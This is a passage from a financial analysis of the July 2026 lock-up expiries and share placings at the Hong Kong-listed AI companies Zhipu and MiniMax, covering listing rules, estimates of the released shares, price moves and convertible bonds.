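(Figures are rounded. The founders' row includes 5 million Class A shares held through MiniMax Matrix.)

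China's one-year ban does not apply to MiniMax because it is a Cayman Islands company, so only a contract could fully lock up most of its early investors.

The exchange expects experienced outside backers, which its guidance calls sophisticated independent investors, to keep at least half of their combined investment for six months. MiniMax named four such investors before its listing: Alibaba, the video game company miHoYo, the venture capital firm IDG, and Image Frame. The guidance would have let them sell the other half in January.

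There is good evidence that the early investors were under a wider ban. Securities Times' *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) calls 9 July the first large release since the listing and reports that it included pre-IPO investors as well as cornerstones. The status of the employee shares is less certain, because a trustee holds them and some employees may not yet have earned the right to sell theirs.

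### How losing the "P" changed the dates

Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules divides specialist technology companies into commercial and pre-commercial. Commercial companies have annual revenue of at least HK$250 million. Pre-commercial companies have less, carry a "P" in their stock names and have longer lock-ups.

| Holders covered by Rule 18C.14 | Pre-commercial company | Commercial company | MiniMax's original end date | MiniMax's new end date |
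|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, executives and key technical staff | 24 months | 12 months | January 2028 | 8 January 2027 |
| Pathfinder investors | 12 months | 6 months | January 2027 | 8 July 2026 |

Pathfinder investors are sophisticated independent investors that backed a company well before it applied to list. At MiniMax they are miHoYo and IDG. Alibaba has a larger stake but is not a pathfinder investor.

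MiniMax narrowly missed the commercial category when it listed, with 2024 revenue of US$30.5 million (about HK$237 million). Revenue rose to US$79.0 million (about HK$615 million) in 2025, and the exchange agreed to reclassify the company. MiniMax announced this on 13 March, and its stock name changed from MINIMAX-WP to MINIMAX-W on 18 March, according to a summary by 00489, a user of the investment app Longport. The remaining "W" marks a company with unequal voting rights.

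After its reclassification, MiniMax still had to apply to the exchange to shorten the lock-ups, and the new end date could not fall before the 30th day after the announcement, 12 April. That limit had no effect, since the ordinary dates for a commercial company were later. MiniMax then published the new schedule, with the founders' lock-up ending on 8 January 2027 and miHoYo's on 8 July 2026.

The change therefore moved the release of 25.8 million shares from January 2027 to July 2026. That is one and a half times the number that could trade before July. The founders, who control most of the votes, also gained the right to sell a year earlier.

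The holdings of miHoYo and IDG increased MiniMax's July release by 16%, from about 164 million shares. That extra supply is too small to account for much of the long fall in its share price after the peak on 18 March, the day the "P" was removed from its stock name.

### Reconciling the MiniMax figures

Sources differ on how many MiniMax shares were released. Yicai counted 107 million, Securities Times almost 146 million and Chan 150 million. Another published count was 153 million, equivalent to just under the 49% that 鲍 gave. HSBC estimated 65%.

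These differences are too large to come from rounding. They make more sense if each source included a different set of holders.

MiniMax's pre-IPO investors held all 171,407,993 of its preferred shares, which became Class A shares. Subtracting the 25,765,128 that belonged to miHoYo and IDG leaves 145,642,865, or 46.44% of the whole company, which matches the percentage in Securities Times. That figure may leave out miHoYo and IDG because neither could sell until 2027 under the schedule in force when MiniMax listed, so a data provider that had not updated its dates would have excluded them from July.

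Subtracting Alibaba's earlier stake of 38.2 million shares as well leaves 107.4 million, or 34.24%, compared with Yicai's 34.25%. That stake therefore seems to explain almost the entire gap between the two figures.

| Published figure | Closest group of holders | Shares in that group (millions) | % of all shares | % of Class A shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 million (Yicai) | Preferred shareholders except Alibaba, miHoYo and IDG | 107.4 | 34.2 | 46.2 |
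| 146 million (Securities Times) | Preferred shareholders except miHoYo and IDG | 145.6 | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| 150 million (Chan) | Pre-IPO investors and cornerstones, without Alibaba or employees | 149.9 | 47.8 | 64.5 |
| 153 million | Preferred shareholders except miHoYo | 153.5 | 48.9 | 66.0 |
| 65% (HSBC) | Everyone locked until 8 July, including employees | 205.1 | 65.4 | 88.2 |

The matches for 107 million and 146 million are close enough to be convincing. Those for 150 million and 153 million are weaker, because MiniMax had dozens of shareholders and several combinations of their holdings could round to the same number. It is also unclear why a count would include IDG but not miHoYo.

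Securities Times, citing the data provider LiveReport, says the release contained both cornerstone and pre-IPO shares. That counts against this reading of the 146 million, because the calculation reaches 46.44% without any cornerstone shares. The newspaper may have described the whole release correctly but printed a count of only one part.

### What HSBC's 65% measures

Anyone who describes the release as 63% of MiniMax is probably dividing by the number of Class A shares rather than by all the company's shares. MiniMax had 232,532,774 Class A shares at the end of June, according to Public Technologies' (2026) summary of a company filing on newly issued shares. The 146 million shares are 63% of that total, and Chan's 150 million are nearly 65%.

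HSBC's figure could have the same explanation, since 65% of the Class A shares is 151 million. But HSBC also estimated MiniMax's free float at 5%, which is correct only as a percentage of all shares. As a percentage of Class A shares, it was 7%. If the explanation is right, HSBC used different totals for the two figures in the same analysis.

A calculation based on all 313.6 million shares fits HSBC's number better. The founders' shares and those for directors' options make up 29.2% and the free float was 5.4%, leaving 65.4%, which rounds to HSBC's number. This suggests that HSBC counted all other holders' shares, including employees', as locked until 8 July, or about 205 million shares.

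Without the uncertain employee shares, the total is 189.6 million shares, or 60.4% of the company. This is the best estimate of the July release if every pre-IPO investor had signed a six-month lock-up. The lower published figures are not reliable as totals, because the cornerstones' 16.5 million shares and the 25.8 million held by miHoYo and IDG also came out of lock-up on that date.

### Why MiniMax's release was so much larger

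The cornerstone investors held similar stakes in the two companies, 5.8% of Zhipu and 5.3% of MiniMax. But MiniMax's free float grew to about 12 times its previous size in July, or seven times by Yicai's low count, while Zhipu's grew to 2.5 times. If China's company law had applied to MiniMax, only the cornerstone investors could have sold in July, and its free float would have roughly doubled.

The size of each release depended mainly on where the company was incorporated and what its early investors had signed before the listing. It did not depend on how well the business was doing in July, except for the MiniMax shares released early because of its higher revenue. This makes the two companies a useful comparison for studying the effect of share supply.

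MiniMax's release was ten times as large as Zhipu's as a percentage of the company, but less than twice as large by value. Caixin reported that Zhipu's released shares were worth about HK$41.3 billion at the 7 July close. Securities Times counted 146 million released MiniMax shares and valued them at over HK$50 billion on the eve of their release. The price falls it reported for the next three trading days imply a starting price of about HK$362. At that price, 189.6 million shares would be worth HK$69 billion.

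The value of the released shares matters because buyers need money to absorb what holders want to sell. Comparing it with the old free float shows how large the new supply was relative to what each market was used to. Zhipu's release added HK$41 billion of shares to a free float worth HK$28 billion, while MiniMax's added about HK$69 billion to one worth only HK$6 billion.

### What the early investors had paid

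MiniMax's pre-IPO investors had much larger profits to protect than its cornerstones, who paid HK$165 a share. MiniMax's listing document gives the price in each private funding round. The Hong Kong dollar prices below use the rate in MiniMax's cornerstone agreements, HK$7.7805 to the US dollar.

| Funding round | Last purchase agreement | Money raised (US$ million) | Price per share (US$) | Price per share (HK$) | Value at HK$362, as a multiple of the price paid |
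|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | December 2021 | 31.0 | 1.69 | 13 | 28 |
| Pre-A | March 2022 | 50.0 | 4.22 | 33 | 11 |
| A | May 2023 | 257.0 | 6.91 | 54 | 6.7 |
| A+ | July 2023 | 50.0 | 8.81 | 69 | 5.3 |
| Pre-B | March 2024 | 654.0 | 10.46 | 81 | 4.4 |
| Pre-B+ | December 2024 | 123.5 | 12.28 | 96 | 3.8 |
| Pre-B++ | August 2025 | 390.4 | 15.14 | 118 | 3.1 |

Dividing the money raised in each round by the price gives a total of 171.4 million shares, which matches the number of preferred shares. The average price was about US$9.08, or HK$71. At HK$362, the average pre-IPO investor had made five times the original investment, and the average cornerstone just over twice. (Some holders may have bought from earlier investors at other prices.)

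MiniMax's shares could fall 54% from HK$362 before a cornerstone investor made a loss, and 80% before the average pre-IPO investor did, so the early investors could sell at a much lower price and still make money. Venture capital funds also have to return money to their own investors eventually, and for many of them July was the first chance to do so. Still, investors who expected MiniMax to keep growing had reason to wait, even with a large profit available.

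Zhipu's early investors could not act on any such incentive in July. Yuan Mei, a research director, told Securities Times after both releases that their effects had differed because Zhipu's allowed only cornerstone investors to sell, while MiniMax's also allowed pre-IPO investors to sell.

### The founders and January 2027

MiniMax's founders, Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi, had 86.1 million shares that stayed locked in July. Yan's side held 79.1 million and Yun's 7.0 million. All but 5 million were Class B shares, which are unlisted. To sell one on the exchange, a founder must first convert it into a Class A share, which cuts its votes from ten to one. The founders therefore have one more reason than other holders to keep their shares.

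The founding team also volunteered to extend its lock-up by 12 months. This made no difference in July 2026, because the listing rules already barred the founders from selling until January 2027. The extended lock-up would end in January 2028, as it would have before MiniMax lost its "P" marker, if the extra year runs from January 2027, or about six months after the existing ban if it runs from July 2026.

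If the extension covers everything the two founders' companies hold, it applies to 27.5% of MiniMax. How binding it is depends on the form it takes. The exchange can discipline a founder who breaks a listing rule, and the other party to a signed contract can enforce it in court. A public statement of intention is weaker, because founders who changed their minds would mainly risk their reputations.

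Zhipu's largest release is due in January 2027, six months after MiniMax's. It covers 178.3 million H shares, seven times the number Zhipu's cornerstones could sell in July. Without counting any newly issued shares, this would raise Zhipu's free float from 43.0 million shares to 221.3 million, about half the company. Yicai expects the release to happen in stages.

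## What share prices did on 8 and 9 July

Zhipu's shares rose 13% on 8 July, the first day its cornerstone investors could sell. MiniMax's shares fell 18% the next day, when its cornerstone and early investors could first sell, and lost another quarter of their value over the following two trading days.

| Closing price, HK$ | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | about 1,790 | 346 |
| 7 July | 1,610 | – |
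| 8 July | 1,825 (+13.35%) | about 363 |
| 9 July | about 2,032 (+11.34%) | 297.40 (–17.98%) |
| 10 July | – | about 269 (–9.68%) |
| 13 July | – | 222.60 (–17.13%) |

(Prices marked "about" come from reported percentage changes or market values.)

### Zhipu on 8 July

Zhipu opened 2.92% lower, at about HK$1,563, and soon afterwards was down almost 10%, as 鲍 reported. The shares then rose to a gain of nearly 15% before slipping back to 8.26% by 11:13, according to 财联社's *智谱破除解禁魔咒 股价低开高走一度涨近15%* (2026). They reached HK$1,918 before closing at HK$1,825, so the day's high was about a third above its low.

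Part of the gain came from a strong market. 董静 reported in *“解禁必跌魔咒”失效？* (2026) that the Hang Seng Tech Index rose nearly 5% that day and Alibaba over 12%. Analysts attributed the rally to low valuations in Hong Kong and to money leaving memory-chip shares elsewhere. MiniMax was up about 17% at one point, although its own lock-up did not expire until the next day.

Zhipu's 13% rise on 8 July also followed a fall. The Standard valued the cornerstones' shares at HK$46 billion at the close on Friday 3 July, which implies a price of about HK$1,790. The shares lost 10% over the next two trading days, so the 8 July close was only about 2% above the previous Friday's. Some investors may have sold ahead of the cornerstones and bought back when heavy selling did not follow. The 13% rise is weak evidence that the release did no harm.

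### The two prices part on 9 July

On the morning of 9 July, Zhipu announced a sale of new shares at HK$1,588, 13% below the previous close. A discount like that usually pulls the market price down, but the shares were up more than 20% at their morning high. 财联社 later reported that Zhipu gained 11.34% on the day its locked-up shares were released. That figure must be for 9 July, because Caixin's closing price for 8 July implies a gain of 13.35% that day.

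MiniMax also rose at first, by as much as 9.60% to about HK$397, and was still up 3.75% around midday. At that point 财联社's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026) said that MiniMax too had broken the "lock-up curse", and credited its shareholders' promises to keep their shares. In the afternoon the price fell to HK$283.80, down 21.73%, before closing at HK$297.40, according to 财新网's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026). MiniMax's market value fell by HK$20 billion that day, to HK$93 billion.

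Securities Times reported that trading volumes rose markedly at both companies after the releases. 财联社 wrote on 17 July that turnover shrank before the releases, jumped on the release days and then quickly fell back. It took this as a sign that the concentrated selling had eased, but a drop in turnover could equally mean that buyers had lost interest. Neither outlet gives daily totals, so short-sale figures are the most detailed data on trading on 9 July.

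Short sellers were most active in Zhipu, the share that was rising. 财联社 reported that they sold a record 1.64 million Zhipu shares on 9 July, up from 254,100 at the start of the month. It valued those sales at HK$2.11 billion, but the two figures do not match, because they imply an average price of HK$1,286, far below the market price. At HK$2,000 a share, HK$2.11 billion would buy just over a million shares. By either figure, short selling had grown at least fourfold.

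Cornerstone investors could now lend their shares, which may have made shorting easier. Buyers in Zhipu's new share sale also had a reason to short. An investor due to receive new shares at HK$1,588 could borrow existing ones, sell them at around HK$2,000 and later repay the loan with the new shares, for a nearly certain profit. Some of the record short selling may therefore not have reflected pessimism about Zhipu.

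Short sales of MiniMax shares peaked too early to explain the fall. They reached 635,800 shares on 8 July, the most since late April, then dropped to 144,800 shares, worth HK$49 million, on 9 July, the day of the fall. Most of the selling pressure that day must have come from investors who owned their shares.

### MiniMax on 10 and 13 July

MiniMax announced its own sale of new shares on 10 July, at HK$268 each, along with an issue of convertible bonds. Its shares closed that day at about HK$269. On Monday 13 July they fell to HK$222.60, bringing the loss over three trading days to 39%.

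The shares were now below their opening price of HK$235 on their first day of trading in January, and 83% below their March high. They were still 35% above the offer price, so a cornerstone investor could sell at a profit.

### What the shareholders had promised

Shareholders in both companies had tried to calm the market before the releases. At Zhipu, cornerstone investors with nearly 70% of the released shares said they were optimistic about the company and would keep their shares. Caixin named four of them: JSC International Investment Fund, WT Asset Management, Optimas Capital and the listed company 凌云光技术 (Luster LightTech).

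JSC, a fund under the state-owned Beijing Financial Holdings Group, had bought 11.99 million shares in the offering, which was 47% of the release and about two thirds of the shares covered by the promises. WT Asset Management had another 3 million.

The MiniMax figure of over 80% measures something different, so it isn't necessarily stronger. 财新网, Securities Times and 财联社 all describe it as a percentage of pre-IPO and cornerstone *shareholders*. Taken literally, that counts investors rather than shares, so a holder of 500,000 shares counts as much as Alibaba with nearly 40 million. The remaining fifth of the holders could have owned far more or far less than a fifth of the shares.

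The published list of names is not enough to establish whether the investors' combined stakes reached 80% of the roughly 190 million shares released. It includes Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG, Aspex, Boyu, Janchor and Martis Fund, along with state-backed investors such as China Life Investment and early backers such as the venture firm Yunqi. The known stakes of the first seven total at least 72 million shares, or 38% of those released. The others would have needed about 80 million more for the total to reach 80%.

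Suppose that the 80% did refer to shares and that everybody at both companies kept their word:

| If every promise held | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Shares released | 25.7 million | about 190 million |
| Covered by promises | just under 70% | 80% |
| Left free to sell | about 8 million | about 38 million |
| As a multiple of the old free float | 0.5 | 2.2 |

So even on the reading most favourable to MiniMax, the promises left its market with far more new supply to absorb than Zhipu's.

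The promises also seem to have been unenforceable. According to *智谱今日迎来首次限售股解禁* (2026) in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), the Zhipu promises first became public through unnamed "people familiar with the matter". None of the coverage mentions a contract, a minimum holding period or a penalty. 财联社 itself noted on 17 July that promising not to sell for now is different from ruling out a sale.

A shareholder that broke such a promise mainly risked its reputation, and only if somebody noticed. Hong Kong law requires investors to disclose when their stake in a class of voting shares falls below 5%. JSC's cornerstone shares were about 5.4% of Zhipu's H shares, so it could not have sold many without telling the market. Most of the others held too little for the rule to apply, so they could have praised the company on Tuesday and sold on Wednesday without disclosing the sale.

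### Who sold MiniMax's shares

Every trade on the exchange goes through a broker, and data services calculate how many more shares each broker sold than it bought. Securities Times listed the brokers with the largest net sales of MiniMax shares on 9 July. It also listed firms where pre-IPO investors had deposited shares before the lock-up expired.

| Broker | Net sales on 9 July (shares) | Named as holding pre-IPO investors' deposits |
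|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2,521,600 | Yes |
| CITIC CLSA | 526,000 | Its parent, CITIC Securities |
| CICC Hong Kong | 469,500 | No |
| Haitong International | 323,600 | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs Asia | 252,300 | No |
| **Total** | **4,093,000** | |

Morgan Stanley's total is the net of many clients' purchases and sales, so it does not identify a seller. One investor might have sold 2.5 million shares, or a hundred clients might have sold 5 million between them while others bought 2.5 million. The total can also include the bank's own trades. For example, Morgan Stanley had issued call warrants on MiniMax, and a bank that has issued call warrants can sell part of its hedge when the share price falls.

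The bank was also a placing agent that week, with UBS, for MiniMax's new shares, as MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* confirms. Those shares were not issued until 14 July, so they cannot be part of the 9 July sales, but the bank's role is another reason not to attribute its total to a single departing shareholder.

Custody records also give some information about who could sell. Shares must be in Hong Kong's central clearing system before they can trade on the exchange, and the system shows how many each bank or broker holds for its clients. A large deposit shortly before a lock-up ends suggests that an early investor has made its shares ready to trade.

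Securities Times linked the deposits at Morgan Stanley to XEP-1 Holdings and to either Nexus Vector or Charoen Pokphand Robot. It could not tell which of the last two it was, presumably because the records give only the custodian and the number of shares, so identifying the owner means matching that number to a known stake. None of the three companies is named among the investors that promised to hold their shares, but that list was incomplete, and investors often own shares through companies with unfamiliar names.

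Investors may also deposit shares without selling them, whether to lend them, pledge them for a loan or have the option of selling. Securities Times named eight firms that had received deposits from pre-IPO investors. They included UBS, Standard Chartered, HSBC, Merrill and CMB International, none of which was among the biggest net sellers. Custody records also lag behind trading because a sale takes two trading days to settle, so shares sold on 9 July left the seller's custodian on 13 July.

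Yuan Mei, the research director Securities Times interviewed, concluded from the broker figures that the sellers were mainly cornerstones and pre-IPO investors. She is probably right. Morgan Stanley's net sales equalled 15% of all the MiniMax shares that could trade before that day, and one broker's clients probably couldn't have supplied that many from the old free float. But this doesn't show which investors sold or whether any had promised not to.

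The same figures suggest that most holders did not sell on the first day. The five brokers' combined net sales of 4.1 million shares were 2% of the shares released. Even if other brokers' clients sold several times as many, holders kept the great majority. The 4.1 million shares were worth HK$1.2 billion at the closing price, while MiniMax's market value fell by HK$20 billion. Buyers were probably reacting less to these sales than to the roughly 186 million shares that could still be sold.

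### Why one rose and the other fell

财联社 partly attributed the split to investors' opinions of the two businesses, which had diverged long before July. JPMorgan had just raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000 because it thought GLM-5.2 would reach more paying customers through cloud services such as Amazon's. Citi had cut its target for MiniMax to HK$533, citing the weak reception of the M3 model.

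These views fit the trend since spring better than they fit the events of 9 July. Citi's reduced target was still 47% above MiniMax's price the day before the lock-up expired, and Citi, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America all recommended the shares. JPMorgan's new target for Zhipu was only 24% above its price on 7 July, and the shares passed it within two days. M3 was more than five weeks old by 9 July, so doubts about it cannot easily explain why MiniMax's shares were up at midday and down 18% by the close.

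Another possible explanation is that MiniMax's early investors had paid very little and wanted to take their profits, but Zhipu's cornerstones had even more profit to take. At the 7 July close, the Zhipu cornerstones' shares were worth nearly 14 times what they had paid, compared with about five times for the average pre-IPO investor in MiniMax. Yicai had raised the concern about profit-taking at MiniMax on 2 July, when MiniMax's price was already back to its level on the second day of trading and many holders still had large gains. An analyst Yicai interviewed, 岑智勇 of 梧桐研究院, had expected releases to hit companies like Zhipu hard because their investors had so much profit to take.

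The type of holder seems to have mattered more than the size of its gain. MiniMax's venture capital backers would have to sell sooner or later, while a state fund like JSC can hold a strategic stake for years. 财联社 overstated the contrast when it described nearly 70% of Zhipu's released shares as belonging to national and local government funds. That percentage covers everyone who promised to hold, including commercial managers such as WT. Still, JSC alone had almost half of the released shares, and MiniMax had no holder that could keep so much of the new supply off the market.

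Yuan also pointed to mainland investors, who had been able to buy Zhipu through southbound trading since 8 June but could not yet buy MiniMax that way. She said this left MiniMax in a "liquidity vacuum". The extra buyers must have helped Zhipu to some degree, but its shares still fell by a third between 22 June and 7 July, and MiniMax rose strongly on 8 July without southbound access. The absence of mainland buyers can help explain how far MiniMax fell once selling began, but not why the selling began on 9 July.

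The size of the release explains the timing. It is also consistent with the share prices on 9 July, when both companies traded in the same market and amid the same general enthusiasm for AI shares that morning. Zhipu rose 11% despite announcing new shares at a discount, while MiniMax fell 18%. Zhipu's much smaller release had already happened, but MiniMax's had only just begun to reach the market.

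But investors had known the date for months and had time to mark the price down in advance, so a further 18% drop on the day requires some surprise. Buyers may have believed the promises not to sell, which would fit the strong morning, and changed their minds when large sell orders appeared. Or Zhipu's announcement that morning may have led investors to expect a similar share sale from MiniMax. They would have been right, and some of the fall on 9 July would then have been a response to expected new shares rather than released ones.

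The falls of 10 and 13 July are even harder to attribute. The close on 10 July was within a dollar of the HK$268 at which MiniMax was selling new shares, which suggests that the terms of that sale affected the price that day more than the end of the lock-up did. By 13 July traders had three reasons to mark the shares down: early investors could still sell, 35.6 million new shares were about to be issued, and the bonds might later add more. Daily prices cannot separate these effects. The whole 39% loss therefore includes at least some of the effect of the new share sale, and only the first day's 18% fall comes close to measuring the effect of the lock-up's end alone.

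## Why both companies sold new shares within days

On 9 July 2026, the day after Zhipu's cornerstone investors could first sell, Zhipu announced a sale of 19.78 million new shares for HK$31.4 billion. MiniMax announced a HK$16.0 billion sale of new shares and bonds on 10 July, the day after its own investors' lock-up ended. Hong Kong's listing rules had stopped both companies from agreeing to such sales during their first six months after listing.

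### The six-month ban on new shares

Rule 10.08, printed in HKEX's *Equity Securities*, bars a company from issuing more shares, or securities that convert into shares, within six months of its first day of trading. It also bars agreements to do so during that period, so a company cannot sign a sale in its fifth month and complete it in its seventh. The rule exempts agreements signed before trading began and disclosed in the listing document, an exemption that presumably covered Zhipu's over-allotment shares in February.

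The ban is meant to protect new investors from being diluted, or asked for more money, soon after they buy (HKEX, 2009). The exchange gave this explanation in a ruling that exempted an unnamed company, but that company was already listed abroad and was raising no money in Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised billions from new shareholders, so they could hardly have made the same case.

If the six-month ban on issuing new shares started the day after a company's first day of trading, it ended on 8 July for Zhipu and 9 July for MiniMax, and each company announced its sale on the first morning it could. If the six months include the first day of trading, each company waited one extra day. The cornerstone investors' lock-ups ended at almost the same time because they also ran for six months from the listing.

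Underwriters usually also require a company to promise not to issue shares for about six months. Rule 10.08 was the firmer barrier because only the exchange can waive it, while underwriters can waive the company's promise.

The ban also helped to keep the shares scarce. A company can normally issue more shares when its price rises sharply, but Zhipu and MiniMax could not. MiniMax sold 35.6 million shares in July to raise HK$9.54 billion. At its March high of HK$1,330, it would have needed to sell only 7.2 million to raise the same amount, if buyers had paid that price.

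MiniMax's shareholders approved a general mandate on 11 June, and Zhipu's did so on 22 June. These mandates let directors issue new shares, up to 20% of the existing number, without another vote. Companies ask for them routinely, so the approvals alone are little evidence that either company was planning a sale. But by 24 June Bloomberg had reported that Zhipu was considering a multibillion-dollar share sale, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026). That news may have caused some of the fall in Zhipu's price over the next two weeks.

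### Zhipu's placing

In a placing, a listed company sells new shares to selected investors, usually below the market price. It can take a day or two, while a public offering takes weeks.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 19.78 million | 35.60 million |
| Price | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| Previous close | HK$1,825 | HK$297.40 |
| Discount | 12.99% | 9.89% |
| Raised before costs | HK$31.41 billion | HK$9.54 billion |
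| Price as a multiple of the January offer price | 13.7 | 1.6 |
| New shares as % of the enlarged company | 4.25% | 10.19% |
| Completed | 13 July | 14 July |

Zhipu's basic offering in January raised HK$4.35 billion. The placing raised seven times as much from about half as many shares. At the January price, Zhipu would have needed to issue 270 million shares to raise the same sum, increasing its share count by 61% instead of 4.44%. Linklaters (2026), which advised Zhipu again, called the placing by far the year's largest share sale in Asia's technology and AI sector.

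The discount came to HK$237 a share, or HK$4.7 billion in total. It was smaller, at 6.72%, when measured against the average closing price of the previous five trading days, HK$1,702.40.

The 8 July close had followed a 13% rise in a single day. The new shares also equalled almost half of the 43 million that could then be traded, and selling that many at once would have lowered the price.

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) names a Hong Kong arm of China International Capital Corporation as the only placing agent. The bank agreed to find at least six independent buyers on a best-efforts basis, meaning it did not promise to take any unsold shares. Zhipu's costs were about HK$36 million, or 0.1% of the money raised, compared with about 1% for MiniMax's placing.

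Zhipu promised the bank that it would not issue or agree to issue more shares, apart from staff awards, until 60 days after completion. That ban ended on 11 September, and the bank could waive it earlier.

### MiniMax's shares and bonds

MiniMax sold its new shares the day after its share price fell 18%. At the same discount to the 8 July close of about HK$363, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 29 million shares instead of 35.6 million. Zhipu received HK$7.4 billion for each 1% of the enlarged company it sold, while MiniMax received HK$0.9 billion.

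MiniMax also borrowed HK$6.5 billion by issuing convertible bonds due in 2027, which lenders can exchange for shares at a fixed price of HK$335. That price was 25% above the placing price and 12.6% above the last close, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax seeks to raise total $16.04 billion via share sale* (2026). A Cayman Islands subsidiary, MiniMax Innovations Limited, issued the bonds. MiniMax guarantees them, so bondholders can claim against the parent company if the subsidiary does not pay.

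If the share price is above the HK$335 conversion price when holders have to choose, they will probably convert. Full conversion would create 19.4 million shares, and MiniMax would keep the money it borrowed. If the price stays below HK$335, MiniMax has to repay the loan in cash. The shares would have to rise 50% from their 13 July price to reach HK$335.

The bonds pay no regular interest, which buyers accept because the right to convert them into shares is valuable, especially when the share price swings as much as MiniMax's. Buyers may still earn a small return when the bonds mature. The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue $6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds, Bloomberg reports* cited sales documents that set the repayment at 102.75% of the amount borrowed. It also gave a 2.75% annual coupon, which the final bonds do not have, so the repayment figure may have changed too. If it did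 not, MiniMax would owe about HK$6.68 billion.

MiniMax calculated that the placing cut founder Yan Junjie's holding from 25.22% of the company to 22.65%, and that full conversion would reduce it to 21.46%. Because his Class B shares carry ten votes each, his share of the votes fell only from about 71% to 69%. The combined holding of shareholders other than Yan and the placing's buyers fell from 74.78% to 67.16%, and would fall to 63.62% on full conversion.

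### How bond buyers hedge

Many buyers of convertible bonds are funds that have no view on the company. They buy the bond and short some of the shares, so a gain on one offsets a loss on the other.

Take a bond with a face value of HK$335, which converts into one share, and suppose its price moves about half as much as the share's. The fund buys the bond and shorts half a share. With invented but typical results for a large move, the trade works like this:

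| Share price | Bond | Short position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises HK$60 | +HK$40 | –HK$30 | +HK$10 |
| Falls HK$60 | –HK$20 | +HK$30 | +HK$10 |

The bond loses less when the share price falls than it gains when the share price rises, because the right to repayment supports the bond's price. The fund therefore profits from large moves in either direction. If the share price hardly moves, the fund loses the borrow fee, and if MiniMax cannot repay the bond, the fund can lose much more.

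Shorting half a share for each share the bonds convert into would mean shorting 9.7 million shares, or 57% of MiniMax's free float before July. Even without Rule 10.08, bonds like these would have been hard to sell in May, when borrowing the shares cost 39% a year. The July lock-up expiry gave hedgers many more potential share lenders.

Initial hedging adds to the selling when the bonds are issued. Later hedging tends to steady the share price, because funds short more shares as the price rises and buy some back as it falls.

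### The free float after July

The new shares more than replaced the whole of each company's old free float. The table adds them to the shares released from lock-ups.

| Millions of shares | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Free float before July | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| Released from lock-ups | 25.7 | 189.6 |
| New placing shares | 19.8 | 35.6 |
| **Free float after the placings** | **62.8** | **242.3** |
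| All the company's shares | 465.6 | 349.2 |
| Free float as % of all shares | 13.5% | 69.4% |
| Free float as % of the listed class | 26.1% of H shares | 90.4% of Class A shares |
| As a multiple of the old free float | 3.6 | 14.2 |

(Figures are rounded, so some columns do not add up exactly.)

These totals assume that every early MiniMax investor had a six-month lock-up and that buyers in the placing could resell their shares immediately. Zhipu's placing agreement restricted new share issues by the company but did not restrict resales by the buyers. The table excludes the 19.4 million shares that MiniMax's bonds could convert into.

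It also leaves out 15.5 million MiniMax shares that were held for employees and whose status in July was uncertain. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a shareholder circular dated 26 August, resolves most of that uncertainty. It counts 20.9 million shares that a trustee still held because staff had not yet earned them. That total equals the 15.5 million plus the 5.4 million set aside for directors' options, so employees could not have sold these shares in July.

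Shareholders' promises to hold greatly reduce the number of shares likely to be on sale. If investors with 70% of Zhipu's released shares and 80% of MiniMax's kept those promises, the shares realistically on sale were about 45 million at Zhipu (10% of the company) and 91 million at MiniMax (26%). Whether or not the promised shares are counted, Zhipu's shares remained much scarcer than MiniMax's.

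### What the money was for

Zhipu had spent HK$4.59 billion of its offering money by 30 June, over 93% of the total, and had HK$308 million left. It planned to spend the placing money by the end of 2027 on three broad purposes:

- research and development, including staff, computing power and the repayment of loans taken out to pay for it
- business expansion, investments and acquisitions
- working capital and other general needs.

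Zhipu did not disclose the split between them. The timetable implies spending about HK$1.8 billion a month, more than twice the rate at which it had spent the offering proceeds. Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) quotes the founder as saying that while the industry hurried to make money, Zhipu needed to "break through upwards".

MiniMax was more specific about how it would use the money. It assigned 80% of the proceeds to AI infrastructure and model research, including new AI chips and fast networks to connect them, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026). Another 10% was for selling its products worldwide and developing its agent software, and the remaining 10% was for general purposes.

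By 21 August MiniMax had spent 77% of the offering money set aside for AI infrastructure and model development. It had spent all HK$2.65 billion of the infrastructure part, and the unspent money was for hiring researchers. MiniMax had originally planned to spend the offering money by the end of 2030.

In its prospectus, which saranormous has posted in translation, MiniMax expected to use US$28.1 million of cash a month and estimated that its money would last until about March 2030. The August circular implies spending an additional US$92.6 million a month on research and infrastructure until the end of 2027.

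However, MiniMax was not about to run out of money. It had US$1.05 billion in available funds in September 2025, before the offering brought in about US$680 million more. By 21 August it had spent only HK$1.0 billion of the HK$15.9 billion it received in July. MiniMax raised the new money to expand faster and could have waited some months for it.

Some of the money will go to Alibaba, which still owns 11.36% of MiniMax. In August the two agreed to raise the limit on what MiniMax can buy from Alibaba's cloud business in 2026 from US$115 million to US$300 million, subject to a vote by other shareholders.

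### Good financing or a warning

Existing shareholders own a smaller percentage after a placing, but whether they lose money depends on the price. Suppose each of the invented company's 100 shares is really worth HK$10. If it sells 10 new shares at HK$15, the company is worth HK$1,150, or HK$10.45 for each of its 110 shares. If it sells them at HK$5, each share is worth HK$9.55. Selling overpriced shares therefore benefits the old shareholders at the new ones' expense, provided the company does not waste the money.

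If scarcity had inflated the two share prices, the placings let the companies turn part of that premium into cash, which they would keep even after the premium disappeared. Zhipu's placing raised HK$67 for every share outstanding after the sale, more than half of what investors had paid per share in January.

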